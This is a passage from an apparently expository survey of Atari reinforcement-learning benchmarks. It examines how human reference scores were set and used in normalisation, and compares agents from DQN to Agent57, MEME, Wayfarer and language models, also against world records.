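The tester's skill is uncertain, because a games tester's job is to find faults in games and two hours is not long to learn one. The tester's scores were also uneven. The tester earned 69,571 points in Private Eye, where DQN earned 1,788, but averaged −8.9 in Tennis and −15.5 in Double Dunk, losing to the computer opponent in both. An agent that loses at Tennis by the same average margin therefore gets a human-normalised score of 100%.

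But the same paper also calls the tester an "expert human", and *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* calls the player whose games supplied its starting positions a "human expert". A reader who sees only the later label could easily assume that the player was an Atari specialist.

The 2015 paper by Mnih and colleagues also set its standard for human-level play below 100%, counting any human-normalised score of 75% or more as broadly comparable with the tester's or better. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* applied the same threshold to Gorila, which met it in 25 of the 49 games on a harder test.

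### Human starts

That harder test, in which agents take over partway through a person's game, is called *human starts*, and it produced another set of human scores. The Gorila researchers took 100 random positions in each game from a human professional's play. The agent played from each position until the game ended or the total playing time, including the professional's, reached 30 minutes.

The human scores for this test cover the same 49 games. The Gorila paper describes the player only as a professional and does not explain how it calculated a reference score for the person who produced the starting positions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* reused these scores and added scores for eight more games, bringing the total to 57: Berzerk, Defender, Phoenix, Pitfall!, Skiing, Solaris, Surround and Yars' Revenge. For ordinary starts, however, the paper had human scores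 for only 49 games, and it credits those scores to Mnih and colleagues.

### Where the 57-game table came from

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a table of human scores for ordinary starts in all 57 games. Its account of the experiments and its appendix do not identify the player or report how long the person practised, how many episodes they played or when each episode stopped.

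Of the 49 games in both the older and later sets, 16 have the same human reference score to within a rounding error. The later score is higher in 23 games and lower in 10. The table below shows nine games, with the human-starts scores for comparison.

| Game | Games tester | Human starts | 57-game table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 8,503.3 | 7,536.0 | 8,503.3 |
| Alien | 6,875.4 | 6,371.3 | 7,127.7 |
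| Boxing | 4.3 | 9.6 | 12.1 |
| Enduro | 309.6 | 740.2 | 860.5 |
| Beam Rider | 5,774.7 | 14,961.0 | 16,926.5 |
| Seaquest | 20,181.8 | 40,425.8 | 42,054.7 |
| Assault | 1,496.4 | 628.9 | 742.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15,693.4 | 15,375.0 | 6,951.6 |
| Fishing Derby | 5.5 | 5.1 | −38.7 |

The later table probably reuses some of the tester's results, because two independent averages of about 20 episodes would be unlikely to match to one decimal place in 16 games.

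Longer episodes could explain many of the increases. In Enduro, Beam Rider and Seaquest, the later reference scores are two to three times the tester's. The human-starts scores, from a test with a 30-minute limit, are higher than the tester's by similar factors. A player who can survive for a long time in these games will score more in half an hour than in five minutes.

Longer episodes cannot explain the decreases, at least in games where points only accumulate, because extra time could not have lowered the average score of the same episodes. The reference for Ms. Pac-Man, one of these games, fell by more than half. Unless the table contains mistakes, DeepMind must have used different episodes, and perhaps a different player, for at least some games. The last two columns are also hard to treat as one measurement, because the Ms. Pac-Man score for whole games is less than half the score for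 games joined partway through.

In Fishing Derby, a contest against a console-controlled opponent, the older human reference score is 5.5, a narrow win, and the later one is −38.7, a heavy defeat. Random play averages −91.7 in both sets. An agent that draws every game scores 0, which gives it a human-normalised score of 94% with the older reference and 173% with the later one.

Researchers have also credited the same numbers to different sources. An unsigned results sheet, *Atari Learning Environment (via OpenAI gym)*, uses human scores from Mnih and colleagues where available. It credits the other six, for Berzerk, Phoenix, Pitfall!, Skiing, Solaris and Yars' Revenge, to a 2020 paper by Badia and colleagues. All six match the scores in the 2015 duelling-network paper. A reader who follows the sheet's credit to the 2020 paper still has to go back to the 2015 paper to find the numbers in print,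 and that paper does not identify the players.

The sheet also mixes the two sets of human scores. For 44 of its 50 games, the human reference comes from episodes of at most five minutes. For the other six, it comes from the later table, whose time limit for people is unknown. The average therefore compares an agent with human scores measured in two different ways.

### One Seaquest score, several percentages

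Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine, shows how much the normalised score can depend on which person set the human reference. Suppose an agent scores 1,397 points and random play scores 68.4, the figure in both of DeepMind's sets for ordinary starts. The agent then leads random play by 1,328.6 points. Dividing that lead by each person's lead over random play gives the following results.

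| Human reference | Human score | Calculation | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, 2013 | 156 | 1,328.6 / 87.6 | 1,517% |
| Games tester, 2015 | 20,181.8 | 1,328.6 / 20,113.4 | 6.6% |
| Expert, 2013 | 28,010 | 1,328.6 / 27,941.6 | 4.8% |
| 57-game table | 42,054.7 | 1,328.6 / 41,986.3 | 3.2% |

The same 1,397 points are 15 times human level in the first row and about a thirtieth of it in the last. All the calculations are correct, but they use different human reference scores. The first comes from a beginner who had barely started to learn, and the later one comes from someone who could evidently keep a game going for a long time.

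The first result also depends on the random reference. The 2013 paper measured its own random program at 108 points in Seaquest, which would make the agent's score (1,397 − 108) / (156 − 108), or 2,685%. The random programs probably scored differently in part because the 2013 program picked a new action on every frame, while DeepMind's picked one on every sixth frame, to match how fast a person can press the button. When Mnih and colleagues let theirs act on every frame as well, DQN's human-normalised score changed by more than 5% in only six games, all of which DQN won easily. The choice matters much more when the beginner is the human reference, because the beginner scored so close to random play that a difference of 40 points nearly halves the denominator.

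### How quickly people learn these games

The difference between the beginner and the tester may be due more to practice than to talent. *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) recorded how people's scores rose as they learned several Atari games. People could play well within minutes, while the best agents of the time needed hundreds of hours of play. The researchers also tested possible explanations for this speed, including whether people benefit from reading instructions or watching someone else play.

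If scores rise that quickly, a human reference depends heavily on how long the person has played before being measured. Five episodes by a newcomer fall in the steepest part of the learning curve, where another 15 minutes of play might change the average considerably. Two hours of practice should get a player past that stage, but not necessarily near the highest score a person could reach with weeks of practice. The tester's results are therefore better evidence of competent play than of the limits of human play.

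People learn new games quickly partly because of what they already know. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied this with a simple platform game of their own, not an Atari game. They made several versions that disguised different kinds of visual information, so that players could no longer rely on their usual expectations. People took about two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 minutes to finish some of the disguised versions. General expectations mattered a great deal, such as that distinct objects are important and that things that look alike behave alike.

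This complicates comparisons that give people and agents the same amount of practice. The Atari 100k test gives an agent almost two hours of play per game, close to the tester's practice time. Those two hours are nearly all the agent's experience, while the tester already knew what a ladder, a ball or an enemy was likely to do. An agent that matches the tester has therefore learned more from the game itself, and one that falls short may still be good at learning but lack the tester's background knowledge. The experiment can't be used to correct Atari scores, because Dubey and colleagues tested only one game and the value of prior knowledge surely varies from game to game.

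### What a better human baseline would need

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) propose standards for measurements of this kind in *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. The paper covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, rather than game-playing agents. They reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the usual methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support many claims of superhuman performance. They recommend, among other things, that researchers test enough people, choose them to represent a clearly defined group, and report how they did so.

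The Atari references predate these recommendations by a decade, but the same questions apply to them.

| | Beginner, 2013 | Games tester, 2015 | 57-game table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1 | 1 | Not stated |
| Experience | None with the Atari 2600 | Professional games tester | Not stated |
| Practice per game | Not stated | About 2 hours | Not stated |
| Episodes per game | 5 | About 20 | Not stated |
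| Time limit for the person | Not stated | 5 minutes | Not stated |

*Sample size* is the most obvious weakness. Suppose a researcher tests m people on a game for n episodes each. The variance of the resulting average, a measure of how much it would change if the researcher repeated the study with new players, is

σₚ² / m + σₑ² / (mn),

where σₚ is the standard deviation of skill between people and σₑ is the standard deviation of one person's scores from episode to episode. With a single tester, m is 1. More episodes reduce the second term but leave the first one untouched, and a study of one person cannot even estimate σₚ.

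If players' skill had a standard deviation of 40% of the average score, and each player's episodes had a standard deviation of 50%, twenty episodes by one player would give a standard error of 42%. Spreading the twenty episodes over ten players would reduce it to 17%. These percentages are invented, but testing more people helps whenever people differ in skill. The extra players would also need practice, and at two hours per game on 49 games, ten people would practise for 980 hours in total. A researcher with a limited budget might do better to test more people on fewer games.

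The *selection* of players also matters, because a random sample of adults, a group of keen players and a group of record holders would each give a valid reference, but for different claims. A result above the average adult's score could support a claim that an agent plays better than most people, but not that no human plays as well. The 2015 scores came from a professional tester, who does not clearly belong to any of these groups, so they support the narrower claim that the agent outscored a practised player under the conditions of that test.

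The two DeepMind sets differ most in how they were reported. The methods section of the 2015 *Nature* paper is short but detailed enough for another team to run a similar test with new players. The paper reports how much DQN's scores varied, but not how much the tester's did. The duelling-network paper does not describe how the later set was measured, so nobody could repeat the measurement from that paper.

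### Can an arbitrary reference still be useful?

Defenders of the score can reply that most of this hardly affects its everyday use. Researchers usually want to know whether one algorithm beats another, and a fixed reference serves that purpose even if the human player was unrepresentative. Some researchers treat the human score as little more than a unit. Lu and colleagues, for example, use it to show the differences between agents in 26 games on one colour scale, a comparison that does not require the human to be a good player.

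The reply is correct within a single game. As long as the human beats random play, changing the human reference multiplies every agent's normalised score by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The reply is also a good reason to keep using old references, because if every team recruited its own players, nobody could tell whether a score had changed because of the algorithm or the players.

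Averages over several games are less secure. For two agents A and B, the difference between their mean human-normalised scores on N games is

(1/N) Σ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ) / (Hᵢ − Rᵢ),

where the sum runs over the games and i marks each agent's score and the references in one game. The human reference therefore decides how much weight each game gets. A low human score gives a game a large weight and a high one gives it a small weight, whether or not the game is a good test of the agents.

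The choice can reverse a ranking. The table below uses raw scores from *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* for DQN and Gorila on two games chosen to show the effect.

| | DQN | Gorila |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing, raw score | 71.8 | 94.9 |
| Assault, raw score | 3,358.6 | 1,450.4 |
| Mean with the games tester as reference | 977% | 1,177% |
| Mean with the 57-game table as reference | 601% | 513% |

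Gorila ranks above DQN with the first set of human reference scores because the human tester won only narrowly in Boxing, so each point an agent scores there adds a lot to its normalised score. In the later set, the human reference is almost three times as high in Boxing and half as high in Assault. This gives Assault more weight relative to Boxing and puts DQN ahead, although both agents' game scores are unchanged.

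With more games, such effects can partly cancel out. The unsigned results sheet reports a mean of 979% and a median of 190.5% for its own agent over 50 games. Recalculating all 50 with the later human references gives a mean of 914% and a median of 188%. Only Gravitar crosses the 100% line, falling from 107% to 84%. The choice of reference set makes little difference to this agent's overall results because the agent scores far above or far below both references in most games.

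The similarity between the two sets of human scores cannot show that either is typical of people in general, because the sets share 16 scores and may share a player. A new algorithm can do better than an old one on both sets even if 100% is easy to reach in some games and hard in others.

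## Scores that learning agents have reported, 2015 to 2026

Since 2015, agents' scores in most Atari games have risen from around the human reference to many times that level. Scores depend heavily on how long an agent trains, and most published results come from one of two kinds of experiment. In the first, an agent plays each game for 200 million frames or more, which is at least 38 days at the console's normal speed. In 2020, an agent trained this way became the first to beat the human reference in all 57 games. In the second, the Atari 100k test, an agent plays each game for less than two hours. Agents in this test easily beat the human reference in some games and barely learn others.

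### From DQN to MuZero

Kumaran and Hassabis report that in 2015 DeepMind's DQN outperformed earlier learning methods in 43 of 49 games, using the same network and settings in every game. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around and knocked out bricks from behind.

In the same experiment, DQN reached a human-normalised score of at least 75% in 29 of the 49 games, as Papernotes' *Nature DQN* reports. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, wrongly describes DQN as better than human level in all 29. The tester still scored higher than DQN in some of them.

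DQN did worst in games where good decisions are rewarded late. In the seven games of the 2013 experiment, it beat the human expert at Breakout, Enduro and Pong but scored far below the expert at Seaquest, Q*bert and Space Invaders. *Learning to Play* attributes the low scores to the need for longer-term strategy in those three games. The 2015 agent scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

Rainbow, DQN's 2018 successor, was stronger but, like DQN, scored poorly in some games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) lists scores from standard 200-million-frame runs of both agents. Rainbow averaged 16,930 points in Beam Rider, compared with DQN's 5,882, and won almost every round of Surround, while DQN lost almost every round. But Rainbow averaged 40 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 0 in Venture.

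Two more DeepMind agents raised the scores much further. R2D2 (2018) learned from many copies of a game running at once and had a memory of earlier parts of the episode. MuZero (2019) learned to predict the consequences of its actions and used the predictions to search ahead. R2D2 beat the human reference in 52 of the 57 games and MuZero in 51, often by a factor of ten or more. In the remaining games, they often failed to learn at all.

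### How Agent57 explores

In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) trace these failures to two problems. In games like Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of correct actions to earn its first points, so an agent that acts at random has nothing to learn from. In Skiing, the agent gets its score only at the end of the run, when it is hard to tell which earlier decisions caused it.

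Agent57 deals with the first problem by rewarding itself for novelty. Its total reward at each step is

r = r(game) + β · r(novelty),

where β sets how much it values novelty compared with points. To calculate the bonus, Agent57 compares the current screen with a memory of what it has seen in the same episode. It then multiplies the result by a factor between 1 and 5, which is larger for situations it has rarely met in its whole training.

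Too much curiosity would distract the agent from scoring, and the right amount differs between games. Agent57 therefore learns 32 policies, or ways of playing, side by side. The weight on curiosity, β, ranges from 0, where only points count, to 0.3. The policies also have different discount factors γ, from 0.99 to 0.9999. An agent looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) decisions ahead, so this range runs from 100 decisions, or seven seconds, to 10,000 decisions, or 11 minutes. The policies with the lowest β have the highest γ, which helps with the second problem.

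At the start of each episode, a controller picks one of the 32 policies. Like the UCT search in Naddaf's thesis, it favours policies that have scored well or that it has seldom tried. It considers only recent episodes, because the policies change as the agent learns, and half the time during training it picks at random. It rates policies by game points alone, so an exploratory policy rates well only if it leads to a higher score. In Skiing, the controller soon settled on a far-sighted policy. In Gravitar and Beam Rider, it began with exploratory, short-sighted policies and later moved towards far-sighted ones that concentrated on points.

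Agent57 passed the human reference in 51 games within 5 billion frames, or 2.6 years of play at 60 frames a second. It passed the reference last in Skiing, after 78 billion frames. The full training budget was 90 billion frames per game, or about 48 years of play. Training took far less time than that because 256 copies of the game ran at once, each faster than the original console. Agent57 learned each game from scratch, so no single trained network can play all 57.

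### Why MuZero had a higher mean and a lower capped mean

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) compares Agent57 with MuZero and with its own agent, MEME. The table gives the paper's summary figures for the 57 games.

| Agent | Frames per game | Playing time | Games above human reference | Mean | Median | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 200 million | 39 days | 49 | 2,856% | 1,006% | 89% |
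| MEME | 200 million | 39 days | 54 | 3,305% | 848% | 98% |
| MEME | 1 billion | 193 days | 57 | 4,087% | 1,185% | 100% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 10.6 years | 51 | 4,998% | 2,041% | 87% |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 47.5 years | 57 | 4,766% | 1,933% | 100% |

After its longer training, MuZero has a higher mean and median than Agent57 but a much lower capped mean. The next table shows why. It converts raw scores from Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues into percentages for three games in which MuZero did extremely well and the six in which it scored below the human reference.

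| Game | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Time Pilot | 28,485% | 24,191% |
| Assault | 27,665% | 12,893% |
| Zaxxon | 7,940% | 2,733% |
| Private Eye | 22% | 115% |
| Pitfall! | 3% | 284% |
| Venture | 0% | 221% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0% | 197% |
| Solaris | −11% | 387% |
| Skiing | −101% | 101% |

Time Pilot alone adds 500 percentage points to MuZero's mean. If MuZero had matched the human reference in the six games where it fell short, its mean would have risen by only 12 points, from 4,998% to 5,010%, but its capped mean would have risen to 100%. Reaching the human reference in every game, the achievement for which Agent57 is known, therefore has little effect on the ordinary mean.

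The Agent57 paper gives a different mean for MuZero, 5,662%. Two of the raw MuZero scores it lists, 6,785,558.64 in Asteroids and 4,549,993.53 in Beam Rider, appear to have one digit too many. Dropping a repeated digit from each gives 678,558.64 and 454,993.53. The mean then becomes 4,998% and the median 2,041%, which match the figures that Kapturowski and colleagues report. The Agent57 paper also cites MuZero's 27,469% in Beam Rider as an example of its remarkable performance, but the corrected figure would be about 2,745%. MuZero's corrected mean is still higher than Agent57's, so the correction doesn't affect the paper's argument.

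The two papers' capped means for MuZero, 90% and 87%, differ because the higher one counts negative scores as zero. Keeping the negative values for Skiing and Solaris gives 87.96%, which truncates to 87%.

Both agents' means also depend on an unusual reference score in Video Pinball. The Agent57 paper gives the random score there as 0, while the 57-game table of 2015 gives about 16,257, close to the human score. Using the 2015 score would raise Agent57's percentage in this game from 5,617% to about 69,200%. Its mean over all 57 games would rise from 4,766% to about 5,880%, and MuZero's from 4,998% to about 6,100%.

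### The narrow margin in Skiing

In Skiing, the player steers downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. Agent57 averaged −4,202.6, the human reference is −4,336.9 and random play scores −17,098.1, so Agent57's human-normalised score is

(−4,202.6 + 17,098.1) / (−4,336.9 + 17,098.1) = 12,895.5 / 12,761.2 = 101.1%.

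Agent57's average is 134 points above the human reference, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report a spread of 607.9 around that average. If the spread is the standard deviation of their six training runs, and the runs are normally distributed, about two runs in five would score below the human reference. The average would have a standard error of about 248 points, nearly twice the lead.

The choice of score also favours the agent. The reported score is the highest average across runs at any point in training. When results fluctuate as much as they do in Skiing, that peak is likely to be partly luck.

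An agent cannot beat the human player by much in Skiing, because the best possible score, −3,272, is only 108% on the human-normalised scale. An R2D2 variant with Agent57's controller scored higher than Agent57, at −3,851, but fell short of the human in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye. Agent57's own result in Private Eye is also uncertain, because its lead was about 10,000 points and the spread was almost 30,000. Agent57's reported averages beat the human reference in all 57 games, but in Skiing the evidence supports a draw better than a win.

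### The same level with far less play

MEME passed the human reference in all 57 games after 390 million frames, or 75 days of play. Agent57 had needed 78 billion frames, which is the source of the factor of 200 in the paper's title. That factor depends only on when each agent passed the reference in its last remaining game. Comparing the agents game by game, Kapturowski and colleagues found that MEME needed 63 times fewer frames on average, ranging from 9 times fewer in Road Runner to 721 times fewer in Skiing.

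MEME keeps Agent57's basic design but learns more from each experience. Agent57 uses an episode to train only the policy that played it, while MEME trains all 16 of its policies on every episode. MEME also changes how it learns the value of an action. Agents like DQN estimate this partly from the value of the situation that follows, and for stability they take that value from an older copy of the network. A rare reward is therefore slow to affect the estimates for the situations that led to it. MEME uses the current network instead, and ignores updates that would push its estimates too far from those of the older copy. In tests on eight games, removing this change hurt performance more than removing any other.

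MEME matched Agent57 in passing 100% in every game, but its mean after a billion frames is lower. Kapturowski and colleagues tuned its settings on eight games that include Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Skiing and Solaris. These are among the hardest of the 57, and the final count includes them. The result is good evidence that one set of settings can work in all the games, but weaker evidence of how MEME would do in a hard game it had not been tuned on. Go-Explore, another agent with very broad success, relied on a way of simplifying the screen that was specific to Atari.

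### Two hours of play: Atari 100k

Few researchers can train agents on billions of frames, and many real tasks do not allow so much practice. The Atari 100k test measures how well agents learn from far less play. Kaiser and colleagues introduced it alongside SimPLe, an agent that learned to predict what would appear on the screen and then trained in a simulation built from those predictions. EfficientZero (2021) adapted MuZero's approach to this small amount of play. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster", 2023) instead used a much larger network without a model of the game. To reduce overfitting, BBF periodically resets part of the network and trains the network to predict its own future internal states.

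Recent papers show how much the result depends on the choice of summary. The first five rows below come from *NASDAQ* (2026), which introduces a learning method of that name. The other three come from *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026), which reports only the interquartile mean (IQM) as a summary.

| Agent | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
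| Rainbow, enhanced version | 54% | 29% | 35% |
| SPR | 65% | 42% | 43% |
| MR.Q | 91% | 40% | 41% |
| NASDAQ | 93% | 34% | 42% |
| DreamerV3 | 125% | 49% | 54% |
| BBF, reduced training | – | – | 84% |
| BBF, network five times as wide | – | – | 72% |
| MeanQ-BBF | – | – | 96% |

DreamerV3, which also practises inside a learned model of the game, has a mean well above the human reference but a median of only half the reference. In Boxing it scored 82 points, which is 683% with the usual references. Its mean over the other 25 games is about 103%. In Alien it scored 1,118 points, or 13%. NASDAQ has a higher mean than SPR but a lower median and IQM, so their ranking depends on the summary used. Some recent papers report several summaries instead of choosing one. *From Observations to Events* (2026), which tests another kind of learned model, gives the mean, median, IQM and optimality gap.

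MeanQ-BBF combines five BBF networks and averages their estimates of each action's value, which reduces the effect of any one network's errors. It beat ordinary BBF in 15 of the 26 games, but needed about eight times as much computation. To test whether the improvement came from averaging or from having five times as many parameters, Feigenbaum and colleagues also trained a single, wider BBF network of similar total size. It did worse than ordinary BBF, which suggests that the improvement came from averaging.

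Because of limited computing resources, all three of their agents made two learning updates for every decision instead of the eight that work best for BBF. The 96% is therefore not an upper limit for the test. It is also not directly comparable with DreamerV3's 54%, which comes from a different set of experiments. MeanQ-BBF improved on BBF when both had the same reduced training, but the middle half of its runs averaged slightly less than the human reference.

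### Does equal playing time make the comparison fair?

An agent in the Atari 100k test plays for about as long as DeepMind's games tester practised, whereas DQN played for 38 days and Agent57 for decades. The agent and the tester still learn under unequal conditions, even apart from the tester's prior knowledge.

How well an agent does after two hours of play depends partly on how much computation its makers allow between decisions, because it can learn from the same stored experiences many times. DQN makes one learning update for every four decisions, so it would make about 25,000 in the test. BBF at its best setting makes eight per decision, or about 800,000. A person can think about a game afterwards but cannot replay every moment of it exactly. In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) study agents that must discard each experience after a single update.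 They describe such agents as notoriously inefficient learners, and their method narrows the gap with agents that reuse experiences by training the network to predict its own future states as well as the value of actions.

Kapturowski and colleagues object that the short limit encourages researchers to focus on games where exploration is easy, and that some games may be impossible to learn from scratch in so little time. A score of 100% on the 26 games is therefore a narrower achievement than 100% on the full set.

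Two hours is also an arbitrary point on the learning curve. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DreamerV3 reaches 4,838 points in Alien after 10 million frames, or 46 hours of play. That is 67% of the human level, compared with 13% in the two-hour result above. The agent could learn the game but needed longer than the test allowed. Equal playing time is a fair basis for comparing how much agents and people learn in two hours. It is a much weaker basis for judging who plays better, because an agent can keep improving long after a person would have lost interest.

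### The ten hardest games in 2026

The games that were hardest for Agent57's predecessors are still difficult for agents with less data. In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado tested their agent Wayfarer on ten games that the Agent57 team had chosen because progress in them was slow. Wayfarer learns from a single copy of the game, one step at a time, as a person does, whereas MEME collects experience from many copies at once.

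Wayfarer's main idea is to discover useful skills, called options, and treat each one as a single action. Crossing a room may take dozens of joystick movements, and an agent that chooses each movement separately is unlikely to get across by chance. An agent that can choose an option such as "go right and down the ladder" needs only a few decisions.

Wayfarer chooses its own skills to learn. It looks for features of the game that change slowly during play, because these often mark places that are hard to reach. For each of five such features, it learns one skill that increases the feature and another that decreases it, which gives it ten skills in addition to the 18 joystick actions. Some slow changes have nothing to do with the player. In Freeway, where the player moves a chicken across a road, one feature at first followed the two slowest cars. To favour features it can control, Wayfarer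 also learns to predict from the screens which action it took. With this addition, the feature followed the chicken.

The table compares human-normalised scores calculated from the agents' average raw scores. Agent57 had 450 times as much training as the others.

| Game | Rainbow, 200 million frames | DreamerV3, 200 million frames | Wayfarer, 200 million frames | Agent57, 90 billion frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
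| Beam Rider | 100% | 213% | 28% | 1,812% |
| Freeway | 115% | 113% | 114% | 110% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1% | 38% | 88% | 197% |
| Pitfall! | 3% | 3% | 3% | 284% |
| Pong | 118% | 116% | 116% | 117% |
| Private Eye | 0% | 38% | 49% | 115% |
| Skiing | 19% | −101% | −99% | 101% |
| Solaris | 7% | 41% | 6% | 387% |
| Surround | 115% | 118% | 101% | 118% |
| Venture | 0% | 0% | 136% | 221% |

Wayfarer's mean over the ten games is 54%, its IQM 65% and its median 69%. The mean is lower largely because of Skiing, without which it is 71%. The gains are largest in games where an agent has to explore. In Private Eye, one of the discovered skills took the player through streets and parks to a gun the player needs, which takes about 600 decisions with ordinary actions. In Pitfall!, Wayfarer learned to cross holes and a deadly puddle but still scored about zero, like Rainbow and DreamerV3, which counts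 as 3% only because random play loses points.

To check whether the skills were responsible for the agent's scores, Lintunen and Machado trained a version without them for 100 million frames. The full agent's median score was 2.5 times as high as this version's, but its mean was only 1.2 times as high, so the skills helped by both measures.

The Wayfarer paper claims the best results among agents that learn from one copy of the game, and claims that Wayfarer matches DreamerV3, which uses several copies. It does not claim to beat Agent57 or MEME. Wayfarer's test was harder in some respects than Rainbow's, in which the agent had fewer actions to choose from and received a signal when it lost a life. After 38 days of play, Wayfarer, a strong agent for 2026, still scores below the human reference in six of these ten games.

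### General-purpose language models

All the agents described so far learned each game by playing it. A language model starts with broad knowledge from text and images and can read instructions, so in this respect it is more like a person than DQN is. Researchers have used language models on Atari games both to advise learning agents and to play the games themselves.

*LLM-Explorer* (2025) describes a system in which a language model guides DQN's exploration. The system raised DQN's human-normalised score in 13 of 15 environments. In Freeway the score rose from 18% to 70%. The paper lists a 127% improvement in Alien, but the score there rose only from 0.26% to 0.59%.

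The most detailed results for language models as players come from *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that accept images, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 ALE games. Each model received the rules, the current screen and a short record of recent play. It then wrote a brief thought and chose one to ten actions, each lasting a tenth of a second. The game paused while the model thought. Every model had ten runs per game, each covering 30 seconds of play, and the game restarted immediately if it ended early.

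Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the language models, and random play ranked near the bottom. Small agents, each trained on a single game, did much better. Fu and colleagues found existing agents of this kind for 16 of the 20 games, and they ranked first in 14. In Breakout, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.5 points in its 30 seconds of play.

The pauses mean that slow thinking cannot explain the low scores. On multiple-choice questions about short sequences of screens, the models were 61% to 100% accurate about what was on the screen, but only 47% to 74% accurate about how things moved. In one Breakout run, Gemini 3.1 Pro said the ball was moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left, and then moved the paddle right five times. Asking a model to reason for longer did not reliably help.

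Giving a model too much history could also harm its play. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to do nothing in 49% of its later turns in Breakout when given a complete record of the run, compared with under 1% when given a short selection. *TextAtari* (2025), another test of language models on Atari games, lists further demands that vary by game, such as long-term memory in Private Eye and predicting the ball's path in Video Pinball.

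These results cannot be converted into human-normalised scores, because the usual human reference scores come from much longer episodes and Fu and colleagues report none for 30-second runs. They also did not test the strongest models available in late 2026. One newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was used only to judge the other models' mistakes. It answered 93% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 86% for the best of the models that played.

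## Re-scoring agents against human world records

Agent57 and MEME scored above 100% in all 57 games, but that mark represents one person's competent play, not the best human play. Marin Toromanoff, Emilie Wirbel and Fabien Moutarde objected to this standard in 2019, in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*. In other games, researchers test their programs against champions, as when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol at Go and AlphaStar played the StarCraft II professional Mana. For most Atari games, the closest equivalent is the world record holder, so Toromanoff and colleagues want to reserve "superhuman" for agents that beat the record.

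The human world records were collected in July 2019 from Twin Galaxies, an organisation that keeps video-game high scores, and cover 58 of the 61 ALE games used. On the usual human-normalised scale, the records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. Rainbow's original results had a median of roughly 200% and a mean of roughly 800%.

These averages cover only 54 games, because four of the 58 have no human reference. Video Pinball's record accounts for most of the mean (the other 53 games average about 14,700%), so the median is the fairer summary. It means that in half of the games, the record holder's lead over random play is at least 44 times the reference player's.

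### The record-normalised score

Toromanoff and colleagues replaced the human reference in the usual formula with the world record, W:

record-normalised score = (A − R) / |W − R|

As before, A is the agent's score and R is the random reference. The formula is part of SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning), a test procedure that also sets rules for training and testing. SABER sorts results into five classes: failing (below 1%), poor (below 10%), medium (below 50%), fair (below 100%) and superhuman (above 100%).

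SABER has no ordinary time limit, so an agent that never loses can collect points indefinitely. One such game would make the mean infinite, so Toromanoff and colleagues count it as 200%.

Within one game, the new reference only multiplies the human-normalised score by a constant, (H − R) / (W − R). Space Invaders shows how small that constant can be. Random play scores 136 points, the human reference is 1,669 and the record is 621,535. Rainbow-IQN, an extension of Rainbow that the same paper introduces, averaged 10,110 points:

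human-normalised: (10,110 − 136) / (1,669 − 136) = 651%

record-normalised: (10,110 − 136) / (621,535 − 136) = 1.6%

The same play is six and a half times human level on the human-normalised scale but "poor" on the world-record scale, where the human reference scores only 0.25%.

Over 58 games, after 200 million frames of training, the two agents had these results:

| Agent | Median | Mean | Records beaten |
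|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

Most of the agents' scores fell in the failing and poor classes. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* gives several reasons, some of which don't show up on the usual scale. In Kangaroo, the agent finds easy points on the first level and never tries to reach the next. Rainbow-IQN scores 9,567 points in this game, which is 319% of human level but 0.7% of the record. In River Raid, shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, while collecting the fuel lets the player play longer. The agent doesn't learn to collect it, so its games are short.

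The few broken records are weaker evidence than they look. Rainbow-IQN broke four, but only in Up N Down did it do so by scoring more points in games that ended. In Asteroids, Atlantis and Defender, it was still playing and scoring when the researchers stopped the test at 100 hours, so they treated its score as infinite. Each of these three games counts as 200%, and together they contribute 10 of the 31 percentage points in its mean score.

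It is unclear whether the agent passed the record in Defender. Rainbow-IQN averaged 24,926 points in half an hour, and at that pace it would need about 120 hours to reach the record of 6,010,500. In Asteroids, it would need about 33 hours. An agent that can survive that long has learned something substantial, but its score reflects endurance that no person could match in one sitting.

### Agent57 on both scales

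Agent57 does much better than Rainbow. Fan and Xiao (2022), in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, give it a record-normalised median of 43.6% and a mean of 125.9%, and count 18 records beaten. Its lead over the usual human reference tells very little about how close it comes to the record in a particular game:

| Game | Human-normalised | Record-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 49,582% | 298% |
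| Kangaroo | 804% | 1.7% |
| Asteroids | 322% | 1.4% |
| Pitfall! | 284% | 17% |
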